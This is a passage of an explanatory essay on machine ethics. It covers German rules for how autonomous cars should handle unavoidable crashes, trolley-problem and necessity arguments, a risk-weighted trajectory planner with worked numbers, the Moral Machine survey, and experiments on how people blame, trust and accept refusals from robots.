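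- Rule 9: The car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and nobody may offset victims against one another. Programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

Rule 9 seems to forbid counting victims and then to allow it. The ban follows a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because killing innocent passengers to save others would have treated them as mere instruments. But programmers write a car's software before anyone knows who will be in danger. The Commission argued that software that reduces everybody's risk equally was in the interest even of the people it later harms. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects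 everyone but harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

The condition that everyone must benefit equally is hard to meet. Suppose a car always steers towards the smaller group. For people who usually walk with their families, this rule might cut the yearly risk of dying in such a crash from 10 in a billion to 6. For a street sweeper who works alone, it might raise the risk from 10 in a billion to 12. The average risk could fall a lot, but the vaccination argument would not justify the rule to the sweeper.

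The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) is the federal government's bill on autonomous driving, which parliament passed the same year. It requires every autonomous car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

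| The car must endanger … | Ethics Commission | 2021 bill |
|---|---|---|
| the boy or an empty parked car | Hit the parked car | Hit the parked car |
| a child or an old man | Age must not count | Age must not count |
| one person or five | No sacrificing one to save five, but no consensus if all six are already in danger | No rule |
| its passenger or a bystander | Passengers have no general duty to sacrifice themselves, but must not sacrifice uninvolved people | No rule |

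Neither text specifies what the car should do about the boy and the person in the parked car. Both forbid it to favour the boy because he is young. Rule 9 might protect the person in the parked car as uninvolved, but the boy was not creating traffic risks in the usual sense either.

Even ranking life above property raises problems. The Commission acknowledged that damage to property can endanger people, for example if a car hits a road tanker or cuts off a city's electricity. It kept the simple rule because the rule was technically feasible and seemed likely to prevent the most harm in most cases. Neither text specifies how large a risk to life must be to outweigh property damage that is certain to occur. The strict ranking for unpiloted aircraft raised the same question.

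The German government (Bundesregierung) left these gaps deliberately. It argued in its reasons for the bill that detailed rules for individual dilemmas would always be incomplete, so a general framework for programmers was more appropriate. A remote supervisor can approve some manoeuvres that break traffic rules, such as crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle, but the car has to handle sudden events itself. France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022) was even more cautious, discussing unavoidable accidents without making a specific recommendation.

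### Is swerving worse than staying in the lane?

Philosophers have studied similar choices since the 1960s through the trolley problem. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may do this, but not that a doctor may kill a healthy patient to transplant his organs into five others. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) follows the philosopher Frances Kamm in treating the trolley problem as the question of why some people are permitted to kill a few to save many while others are not.

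One proposed answer is that harming someone is worse than allowing harm. The doctor would kill one patient, whereas otherwise he would only fail to save five. This distinction does not justify keeping the car in its lane, because both options involve harming someone. Swerving would kill the person in the parked car, and staying would do more than let the boy die, because the car itself would hit him, and a company put the car on that street.

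A better argument is that the boy is already in the car's path, while the person in the parked car is in no danger until the car swerves. Nyholm reports that the philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White find the early trolley literature useful for this distinction between involved and uninvolved people. The distinction is a reason for the car to stay in its lane, but not an absolute one. If swerving would bruise the person in the parked car and save the boy's life, most people would want the car to swerve. The duty to spare uninvolved people is best treated as a prima facie duty in W. D. Ross's sense, which can decide the matter when the expected harms are similar.

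Responsibility for the danger may also matter. Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen both hold that someone who recklessly creates a dangerous situation may have to bear more of the risk. This is plausible for a driver who runs a red light, but not for a small boy chasing a ball. The law also expects more of drivers than of pedestrians. In *Eagle v Chambers* (2004), the English Court of Appeal gave a driver the larger share of liability for hitting a pedestrian who was walking dangerously along a dual carriageway.

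### Necessity, and decisions made at a desk

Courts have sometimes judged people who killed one person to save others. Such people may plead necessity, the defence that breaking the law was the only way to prevent something worse. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing a companion to eat him. But in 2000, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one. Without it, both would have died within months.

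The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed using this law to decide how a car should distribute unavoidable harm. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions*, a reply to his proposal, says he hoped that people could agree on the answer even if they disagreed about the moral principles behind it, and argues that his answer does not achieve this.

One could justify the operation on the twins by saying that one death is better than two, that the weaker twin would have died soon anyway, or that a court had approved it after hearing the evidence. People who agree about the verdict can disagree about the reason, and each reason would lead to a different program for a car. The first would let a car kill one bystander to save two people. The second would not, because the bystander would otherwise have lived. The third would require someone with public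 authority to approve the program.

It also matters whether necessity is an excuse or a justification. If the law only excuses people who panic in an emergency, the defence cannot cover a programmer who calmly chose a victim months earlier. Mitsch (2018) makes this argument in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren* under German law, which requires a present danger that nobody can avert in another way. There is no present danger while the programmer is at work, so the programmer averts nothing and instead creates a danger for whoever is in the path of a future swerve. The German excuse is also meant for people who save themselves or someone close to them, which does not describe a programmer.

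Mitsch's argument rules out the excuse, but a rule made in advance can still be justified. Hospitals decide before a disaster which patients they will treat first, and writing the plan in advance does not make it less justified. A rule for swerving needs a stronger justification, since it directs harm at someone instead of rationing help. The company also has more options than a driver with half a second left, who can only brake or steer. Its developers have months to work on the car and can make it pass parked cars more slowly.

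A company therefore cannot plead that it acted in an emergency. It has to defend the rule itself and show that it did what it reasonably could to prevent the situation. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving took a similar view of liability, comparing these systems to airbags. On this view, a death caused by a faulty airbag remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every reasonable precaution. The 2021 bill makes this easier to check because it requires the car's keeper to store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves.

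### What trolley cases leave out

In 2016, Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, identified three differences between trolley cases and the programming of real cars:

- One bystander decides about the trolley on the spot, but many people decide about a car's software, well in advance.
- Trolley cases set questions of legal and moral responsibility aside, and a car company cannot.
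- The bystander knows exactly who will die on each track, but a car has only uncertain estimates.

Other critics doubt that such cases will occur at all. Nyholm reports Rebecca Davnall's argument that a car in working order should always brake hard, because this is safer than swerving. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash would also be going too fast to make a meaningful choice. In *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction" and finds the hard questions in everyday ones, such as how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing. The car makes these decisions constantly, and society has to balance the interests of all road users.

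The early crashes support the critics. In 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a white truck that its sensors had failed to distinguish from the bright sky, and the man in the Tesla died. The same year, a Google car hit a bus after its software wrongly predicted what the bus would do. Neither crash involved a choice between victims, and the remedy for both was better engineering.

The novelist Dorothy Allison objected more generally to choices between saving five people and saving one when there is only one lifeboat. She thought the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. This is a good question for manufacturers, and Rule 5 requires them to ask it. But it doesn't help anyone decide whom to save once the boat is in the water, or what a car should do once its brakes have failed.

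The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases as idealisations. Physicists use the ideal gas law although no real gas obeys it exactly, and an unrealistic crash can likewise help people work out what matters to them. Keeling is right that an unlikely case can be instructive, but a principle that works when every outcome is certain may give no guidance when the car has a 30% chance of hitting one person and a 50% chance of hitting another. The two people's claims still conflict, but the question is now how much risk each should bear rather than whom to hit. The same question arises whenever a car overtakes a cyclist.

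### Sharing out the risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner around this question. It repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts them into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if no better kind is available.
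3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available level.
4. It follows the one with the lowest cost.

The risk R to a person is the probability p of a collision multiplied by the harm H, which runs from 0 to 1. The planner estimates harm from the speeds, masses, angle and point of impact, using American crash data. It ignores age and sex. Mass makes a large difference because the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5, according to the formula.

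When a trajectory is valid, its cost also includes comfort and progress towards the destination. Otherwise only the risk cost counts:

J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ − w₁J₄

The weights w determine how much each principle matters. For n road users, the terms are:

- Overall risk, J₁: the average of everyone's risk.
- Equality, J₂: the average difference in risk between two road users.
- The worst-off, J₃: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
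- Responsibility, J₄: a discount for the risk to people who helped to cause the danger. A person's share of responsibility r is at least 0 and always below 1.

The maximum acceptable risk is the fifth principle. The discount, J₄, is meant to reduce a responsible person's weight in J₁ without rewarding the car for endangering them. The printed formula for J₄ is Σ rᵢRᵢ, which is not divided by n as J₁ is. Taken literally, with two road users, it would give the car a reason to increase the risk to one whose r was above 0.5. Dividing J₄ by n removes the problem.

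### A worked example

Here is Scheutz's case with invented numbers. The car can either brake in its lane or brake while swerving.

| Person | Risk if the car stays in its lane | Risk if the car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Boy | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 |
| Person in parked car | 0 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Passenger | 0 | 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.08 |
| Total | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Greatest individual risk | 0.18 | 0.10 |

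A car that minimises total risk stays in its lane. A car that protects the person at greatest risk swerves. With every weight and γ set to 1, and nobody held responsible, the planner also swerves:

| Term | Stay in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Equality | 0.120 | 0.053 |
| The worst-off | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Risk cost | 0.780 | 0.520 |

Even with equal weights, the worst-off term dominates the other principles because it leaves out probability. If the chance of hitting the boy while swerving were one in a million instead of one in twenty, this term would still be 0.4. The unpiloted aircraft's labels had the same fault. Raising γ reduces the term, to about 0.08 for staying in the lane and 0.01 for swerving when γ = 5.

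The equality term can also make the planner choose a trajectory that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose two cyclists face risks of 0.04 and 0, and another trajectory would raise the second cyclist's risk to 0.04 and leave the first's unchanged. The average risk rises from 0.02 to 0.04, but the difference falls from 0.04 to 0. If the greatest possible harm is the same on both trajectories and the terms have equal weights, the weighted total falls by 0.02, so the planner chooses the second trajectory. A designer can prevent this by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

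The cost also leaves out some things that matter morally. The person in the parked car might object that they were in no danger until the car swerved, and no term accounts for this. If the boy broke a traffic rule by running into the road, the responsibility term would give his risk less weight. The planner does not consider age, so it could not adjust that weight because he is a child. A ban on ranking people's lives by age should not prevent a car from taking into account that a child is not to blame.

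### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not factor in risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenes from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They weighted the ethical principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

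Most risks were close to zero, so the team looked at the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision hurts them more. The accidents are weaker evidence, because there were few of them and the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to other road users.

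These results suggest that a car can protect others with little added risk to its passengers, but they do not cover the hardest choices or show which weights are right. In real traffic, the planner would also need accurate risk estimates, and it considered only one source of uncertainty, other people's movements.

Planners usually calculate risk from the car's point of view, although the same manoeuvre may be safe for the car and dangerous for somebody else. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all the road users. An engineer could use this to find out who is put at greater risk when the car is made safer. Neither the planner nor the collision scores in a rulebook would determine how much of that risk they should have to bear.

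### The Moral Machine

Geisslinger and colleagues think society should agree on the weights, and they plan to ask road users what they prefer. The largest survey on self-driving cars and unavoidable crashes is the Moral Machine, a website created by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It showed people cartoons of a car that had to kill one group or another, such as three grandfathers or four toddlers, and asked what the car should do.

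In 2018, Awad and colleagues published results from about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. On average, people preferred to save humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. Countries differed in how strongly people favoured the young and law-abiding pedestrians.

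Members of the same team also found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but wanted their own to protect its passengers. Manufacturers may be tempted to build cars that favour passengers. According to Nyholm, a Mercedes representative said in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. If owners could choose how much weight their cars gave to each person's safety, many would probably also put occupants first, and people outside the cars would bear the extra risk.

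The researchers argue that such surveys are necessary because people will not use cars whose behaviour they reject. They write that ethicists' work "would be useless if citizens were to disagree with their solution". According to Nyholm and Smids, the team proposed using people's intuitions as a starting point for debate about how to program cars, so it was not asking programmers simply to copy the majority.

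The philosopher John Harris objects that society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. He also rejects the idea of a machine that selects people to die. The scholar Nassim JafariNaimi argues that the format reduces ethics to numbers and hides the uncertainty of real situations. The participants were volunteers who had found a website, so they were not a representative sample of their countries' populations.

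The preference for the young was one of the strongest in the survey, but German law forbids a car to act on it. Rules against discrimination exist partly to protect people from what a majority would choose, so a survey cannot settle the question and is no reason to repeal this rule. The result does suggest that regulators may have to explain the rule after a crash in which a car did not favour a child.

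A survey could help more with the weights if it covered the choices a planner makes. For example, researchers could ask people whether they would accept an extra risk of one in ten million per journey as passengers if it reduced the risk to cyclists by three in ten million. They could put the same question to people who mostly cycle, and to people who do not yet know which group they will be in.

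## How people judge a robot that has to break a norm

In the Moral Machine experiment, people judged what a car should do in an impending crash. Other experiments measure how much people blame a machine that has already broken a norm, whether they still trust it, and whether anything it tells them afterwards changes their judgment.

### One miner or four

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, has studied how people judge such robots with Scheutz and others since 2015. In their usual story, a repairman or a repair robot is checking the rail switches in a coal mine when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes and steering. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and all four will die. Switching it to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. Doing nothing breaks the norm of rescuing people in danger, and switching the train breaks the norm against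 killing. Participants read which option the repairman or robot chose, then say whether it was morally wrong and how much blame he or it deserves.

The first results suggested a double standard. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) found that people generally thought a human was permitted to sacrifice the one miner, but blamed him more for doing so than for standing by. According to the review of early studies in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people found the same sacrifice more permissible for a robot and blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. But the review also cites a study by Komatsu and colleagues in which people's judgements of wrongness did not differ between humans and robots.

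Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, repeated the test in 2016 in three online experiments with 1,997 people in all. Most participants also saw pictures of a man, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. They rated blame on a slider that ran from "none at all" to "the most blame possible". These are the average ratings for the man and the mechanical robot in the first and third experiments:

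| Version of the story | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, neutral wording | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third experiment, with a picture | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The second and largest experiment did not replicate this pattern. People blamed the mechanical robot 13.4 points more for acting than for doing nothing, and the human 18.1 points more.

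The double standard was small even where it appeared. The published test statistics imply that it accounted for about 2% of the variation in blame in the first experiment and between 1% and 2% in the third. In the text-only version, the reported p-value of 0.031 fits a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. The double standard also depended on wording, and it disappeared in the first experiment when the story described the choice as whether to "direct the train toward the single miner".

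Malle and Scheutz concluded that people apply the double standard only to robots that look mechanical, because participants blamed the humanoid robot much as they blamed the man. This is suggestive, but in the first experiment the difference between the two robots could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Participants also judged the AI system, which had no body, much like the man, and the researchers could not readily explain why.

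Between 23% and 36% of participants in each experiment rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent. Many of them set the blame slider to zero, which lowers the averages for robots, but leaving them out did not remove the pattern.

In 2025 the team published a larger set of 13 studies, *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*. People held humans and robots to broadly similar norms, but they blamed robots more than humans for declining to sacrifice one person to save others. This difference now looks more reliable than the one for acting, although in the 2016 table the gap for declining is only 4 to 7 points and the gap for acting is 16 to 27. People may blame humans less for declining because they sympathise with a human who faces an impossible decision but not with a robot, though the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

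Results from other stories vary even more. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed humans and machines equally for violating norms. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a military strike that would prevent a possible terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. In the mine story, people blamed the human more for killing. The pilot's place in a chain of command may explain the reversal.

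People also care about whom a robot saves, not only how many. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that they disapprove of a rescue robot that saves two drunk people who caused an accident instead of one innocent victim, but accept either choice from a human lifeguard. A manufacturer that programmed its robots to sacrifice one person for several and expected the public to forgive them would be relying on a small effect that varies with the scenario.

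### Explaining a violation and justifying it

An explanation gives the cause of an action, and a justification also names the norm or value that the action served. Suppose the hotel robot enters a guest's room because the smoke alarm there is sounding. It could explain its entry by telling her that its sensor registered the alarm, and justify it by adding that protecting her life mattered more than her privacy.

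In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Phillips and Malle (2025) compared justifications with explanations in three experiments with 3,596 people. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people can blame a robot for one decision and still appreciate its general ability to make decisions.

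This is plausible because a guest who would rather have been left alone learns from the justification that the robot took her privacy into account and what it ranks above privacy, neither of which she could learn from a bare report about a sensor. She can then predict what the robot will do next time.

*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors* found little evidence that a robot's reasons affect people's moral judgements. The robot defended morally ambiguous behaviour in one of five ways: as good for itself, good for others, morally good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the choice of defence had no significant effect on their moral judgements or their trust. When the robot was in the room, the only effect on moral judgement was that people held it less responsible for one kind of behaviour if it appealed to what was normal. One possible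 reason these results differ from Phillips and Malle's is that calling an action "logical" does not identify which norm the robot broke and which it put first.

Apologies and promises have had mixed results in repairing trust in robots. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, suspected that this was because people differ in how much of a mind they attribute to a robot, so an apology might work better on someone who believes the robot can feel. They tested apologies, denials and promises on 400 people after a robot had made mistakes, and found that these beliefs affected how well apologies and denials worked.

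A robot that drops a box by mistake can sensibly promise to be more careful. The hotel robot's violation was justified, so it cannot honestly promise to stay out next time, because it ought to go in again if the alarm sounds. It can still apologise for frightening the guest while standing by its decision. The experiments tested apologies and promises after mistakes, and justifications after hard choices, so they do not show which would work best after the same violation.

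The effectiveness of justifications is also a danger, because a justification in these experiments is something the robot tells people, and it can sound good without being true or adequate. The risk is greater if the robot runs on a language model than if it runs on rule-based software like that of Kasenberg and colleagues.

### What to say when refusing a command

A robot that refuses an order breaks the norm of obeying its user to keep a more important one. Sometimes it has two reasons to refuse. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues imagine a woman who asks a robot to bring her a coworker's backpack so she can try to guess his computer password. Helping her would be wrong, and the robot's arms are too weak to carry a backpack.

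If the robot mentions only its weak arms, she may conclude that it would help if it could. If it says only that the act would be wrong, she may think it can carry backpacks. Giving both reasons avoids these misunderstandings, but mentioning its arms may make the moral objection sound less serious.

The team tested this in 2025 with videos of a Nao robot. A man or woman in the video tells it to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabby, who is asleep. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee, so both the wrongness and the difficulty vary. Each of 97 participants saw three of the nine combinations and picked the best of four refusals each time:

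| Reason the robot gives | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| It would be wrong, and the robot might fail | 126 | 43% |
| The robot might fail | 13 | 4% |
| None | 20 | 7% |

People wanted the moral reason in 89% of cases and split almost evenly over whether to add the practical one. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the task changed their preferences. One participant who wanted only the moral reason wrote that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Others thought the practical reason would discourage people from asking again, or help a user who might later ask the robot to throw something away.

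The experiment probably understates the value of the practical reason, because the researchers had already told participants what the robot found difficult, and an owner who does not know this has more use for the information. Participants also considered all the requests fairly bad, rating even the one with the empty cup 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness, so the results may not apply to borderline requests. A sensible default would be for the robot to give the moral reason first and add the practical one if the user might otherwise overestimate the robot's abilities.

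### Should a refusal match the offence?

People usually rebuke a thief more sharply than a prankster, and a robot could do the same. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, tested this with 200 people online, repeating an earlier experiment on 31 engineering students. In their videos, Riley and Sam are building circuits with a robot that keeps their score and gives out codes for their pay. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to tamper with the pay codes, help with cheating, join in bullying Sam, or play a prank. The robot objects in one of four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7:

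| Style | How the robot speaks | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Directly, without softening | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal | Directly, with apologies or references to rules | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Friendly | Informally and indirectly, as one of the team | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting | In generalities and understatements | 4.05 | 5.14 |

The direct styles did better on both measures. One participant complained that the robot's vague replies did not even amount to a yes or a no.

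Mott and colleagues found that people considered the blunt style the best match overall, whatever Riley had asked for. This is evidence against the view that harshness should match the offence, which predicts that blunt replies would seem most fitting for the pay codes and gentler ones for the prank. The researchers still recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot adjusts its tone to the severity of the request but always speaks directly. Their experiment supports the directness more than the adjustment of tone. They point out that other studies have found that proportion matters, and say their own four requests may have covered too narrow a range. Hanson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a robot became less likeable when its politeness did not suit the seriousness of the violation.

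The severity of a refusal depends only partly on its tone. Some participants wanted to know whether Riley had made such requests before, which might justify a sharper answer. Others asked whether the robot had authority over the team or would report what it had heard. A polite refusal followed by a message to Riley's manager is harsher than a blunt one with no report. Designers of workplace robots should therefore decide when the robots will report people, and tell users in advance.

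### Approval is not correctness

All these studies measure what people approve of, which may not be what is right. If the finding about appearance is correct, a manufacturer could reduce the blame its robot receives for sacrificing someone by making the robot look more mechanical, even though this would not make the sacrifice any more justified.

Critics of norm-compliant robots argue that a norm can be a bad guide even when a whole community follows it. The people who choose a robot's norms may overlook the norms of others. For example, a receptionist robot that asks every visitor to uncover their face will offend some religious women. Norms can also be paternalistic, as when a robot ignores adults who swear. Letting users vote would not solve this, since a norm that wins by 51% to 49% leaves almost half of them with a robot that behaves badly by their standards.

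Behaviour does not reliably reveal what people want. Students have gone along with heavy drinking because each wrongly believed the others approved of it. A robot that learned from watching them would copy the norm and make it look more popular than it was. Sometimes people follow a norm out of habit even though they condemn it, for example by taking orders from women less seriously than orders from men. Norms also go out of date, as shaking hands did within weeks in 2020. Robots can change norms too, since people who get used to barking commands at a machine may start talking to each other that way.

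In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020), Malle, Rosen and colleagues had already proposed a method that answers part of this criticism. They first ask members of a community which norms apply in a given place. A program then proposes actions, and people correct it. A physical robot goes into use only after repeated rounds, including tests in virtual reality, and it continues to learn from feedback.

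They represent a norm with five elements:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the type of norm, such as a requirement or a prohibition, and f is how strongly people demand that others follow the norm. P is how many people comply. In a library, the demand for silence might be strong even if half the readers whisper, so a robot that only counted whisperers would miss the norm.

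Norms depend heavily on context. When 80 people listed norms for eight places, including a library, a beach and a cave, 70 of the 80 most common requirements applied to only one place, so a designer could not have written one list for all eight.

Continued feedback helps with norms that go out of date, and naming the community makes it easier to notice whose norms are missing. But feedback does not solve the problem of the students, who demanded heavy drinking of each other and complied, so both f and P would be high for a norm that many of them disliked. Private interviews might reveal their dislike. Feedback also cannot protect a minority from a sincerely prejudiced majority, so a robot needs limits that its users cannot remove, such as a ban on discrimination. The critics do not want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots, and they recommend involving marginalised groups in the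 design.

### What dilemma studies leave out

Scheutz has also criticised the kind of research he helped start. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that experiments have concentrated on brief encounters between one person and one robot and neglected touch, competing interests, groups and long-term effects. They describe a robot playing a clapping game with a child. The child makes a mistake and pushes the robot, and a parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot detects that the child is upset, shows a game on its screen and invites the child to sit on its warm lap.

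The robot may be undermining a parent who is trying to discipline a child, though nobody is in danger. It might also be teaching the child to go to a machine for comfort, but a single laboratory visit could not show whether that happens. Arnold and Scheutz also ask whose interests a robot serves when a hospital or a relative bought it for someone else. A companion robot that hears a patient's secret might have a duty to the patient to keep it and a conflicting duty to the hospital to report it.

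Researchers who use dilemmas can reply that these stories force people to weigh one norm against another, and that changing a single detail, such as who pulls the switch, shows what affects their judgement. Researchers don't have that control in a family's living room. This is a good reason to use dilemmas to find out whether people have a double standard, but not to study how their reactions change over time. A justification that restores a guest's trust once may irritate her the tenth time, and the short experiments described here could not have detected this.

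### Who owes the apology?

A person harmed by a justified violation may still be owed something. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, and people would think less of him if he felt nothing. When a driverless car hits a child, nobody is in the driver's position. If robots cannot feel regret, it is unclear who should do what the driver would have done, such as visiting the family.

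On one view, nobody owes an apology if the robot did the right thing, because nobody did wrong. In McConnell's terms, regret is appropriate but remorse is not. People affected may still be owed something, as in W. D. Ross's case of someone who rightly breaks a promise. For example, a guest whose door the hotel robot broke down should not have to pay for it.

Another answer is that the robot should apologise, since it is on the spot and can immediately speak and start to put things right by cleaning up or calling for help. But an apology normally expresses regret and commits the speaker to something. A robot that feels no regret can only deliver an apology on someone else's behalf, and it has no money to pay for a damaged door. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, 2022) introduces a collection of papers on whether social robots could have moral or legal status.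 Even if a robot were a legal person, somebody would have to supply the money it paid out.

Letting the robot take the blame could also shield the people behind it. In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed one of two agents, the less they blamed the other, whether the agents were humans or machines. A company might therefore benefit from a robot that apologises movingly in the first person. Having the robot name the responsible company and explain how to contact it would be more honest.

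The case for holding the maker responsible is that it chose the robot's priorities and is usually the only one that can change them in every copy. If a regulator ranked those priorities, the maker can fairly object to being blamed for the ranking, and the regulator should defend it instead. The maker may also object that the robot learned its behaviour from its users, but this objection is weaker because the maker decided to sell a robot that learns this way.

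The operator, here the hotel, put the robot in the building and profits from it. The hotel also knows the place and can often prevent a conflict by changing the robot's duties or the room. But it may have no access to the software and no way to predict an unusual decision.

These positions are compatible if the obligations can be divided among the parties. In the hotel case, the robot can tell the guest at once why it came in. The manager should apologise for the fright and pay for the door, because the guest is the hotel's customer and should not have to find out who wrote the software. If the alarm was real, the manager can do this without admitting a mistake, much as Lane's virtue of taking responsibility does not depend on fault. If the robot mistook a ringing phone for an alarm, it had no justification for entering, and the maker owes the hotel a repair and perhaps the cost of the door.

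There may also be no suitable party left, for instance if the maker has gone out of business. Insurance could still pay for the door, as it does in Britain when a self-driving car causes damage. But if nobody can correct the robot's priorities any more, the hotel should stop using it for work in which it might have to break down a door.
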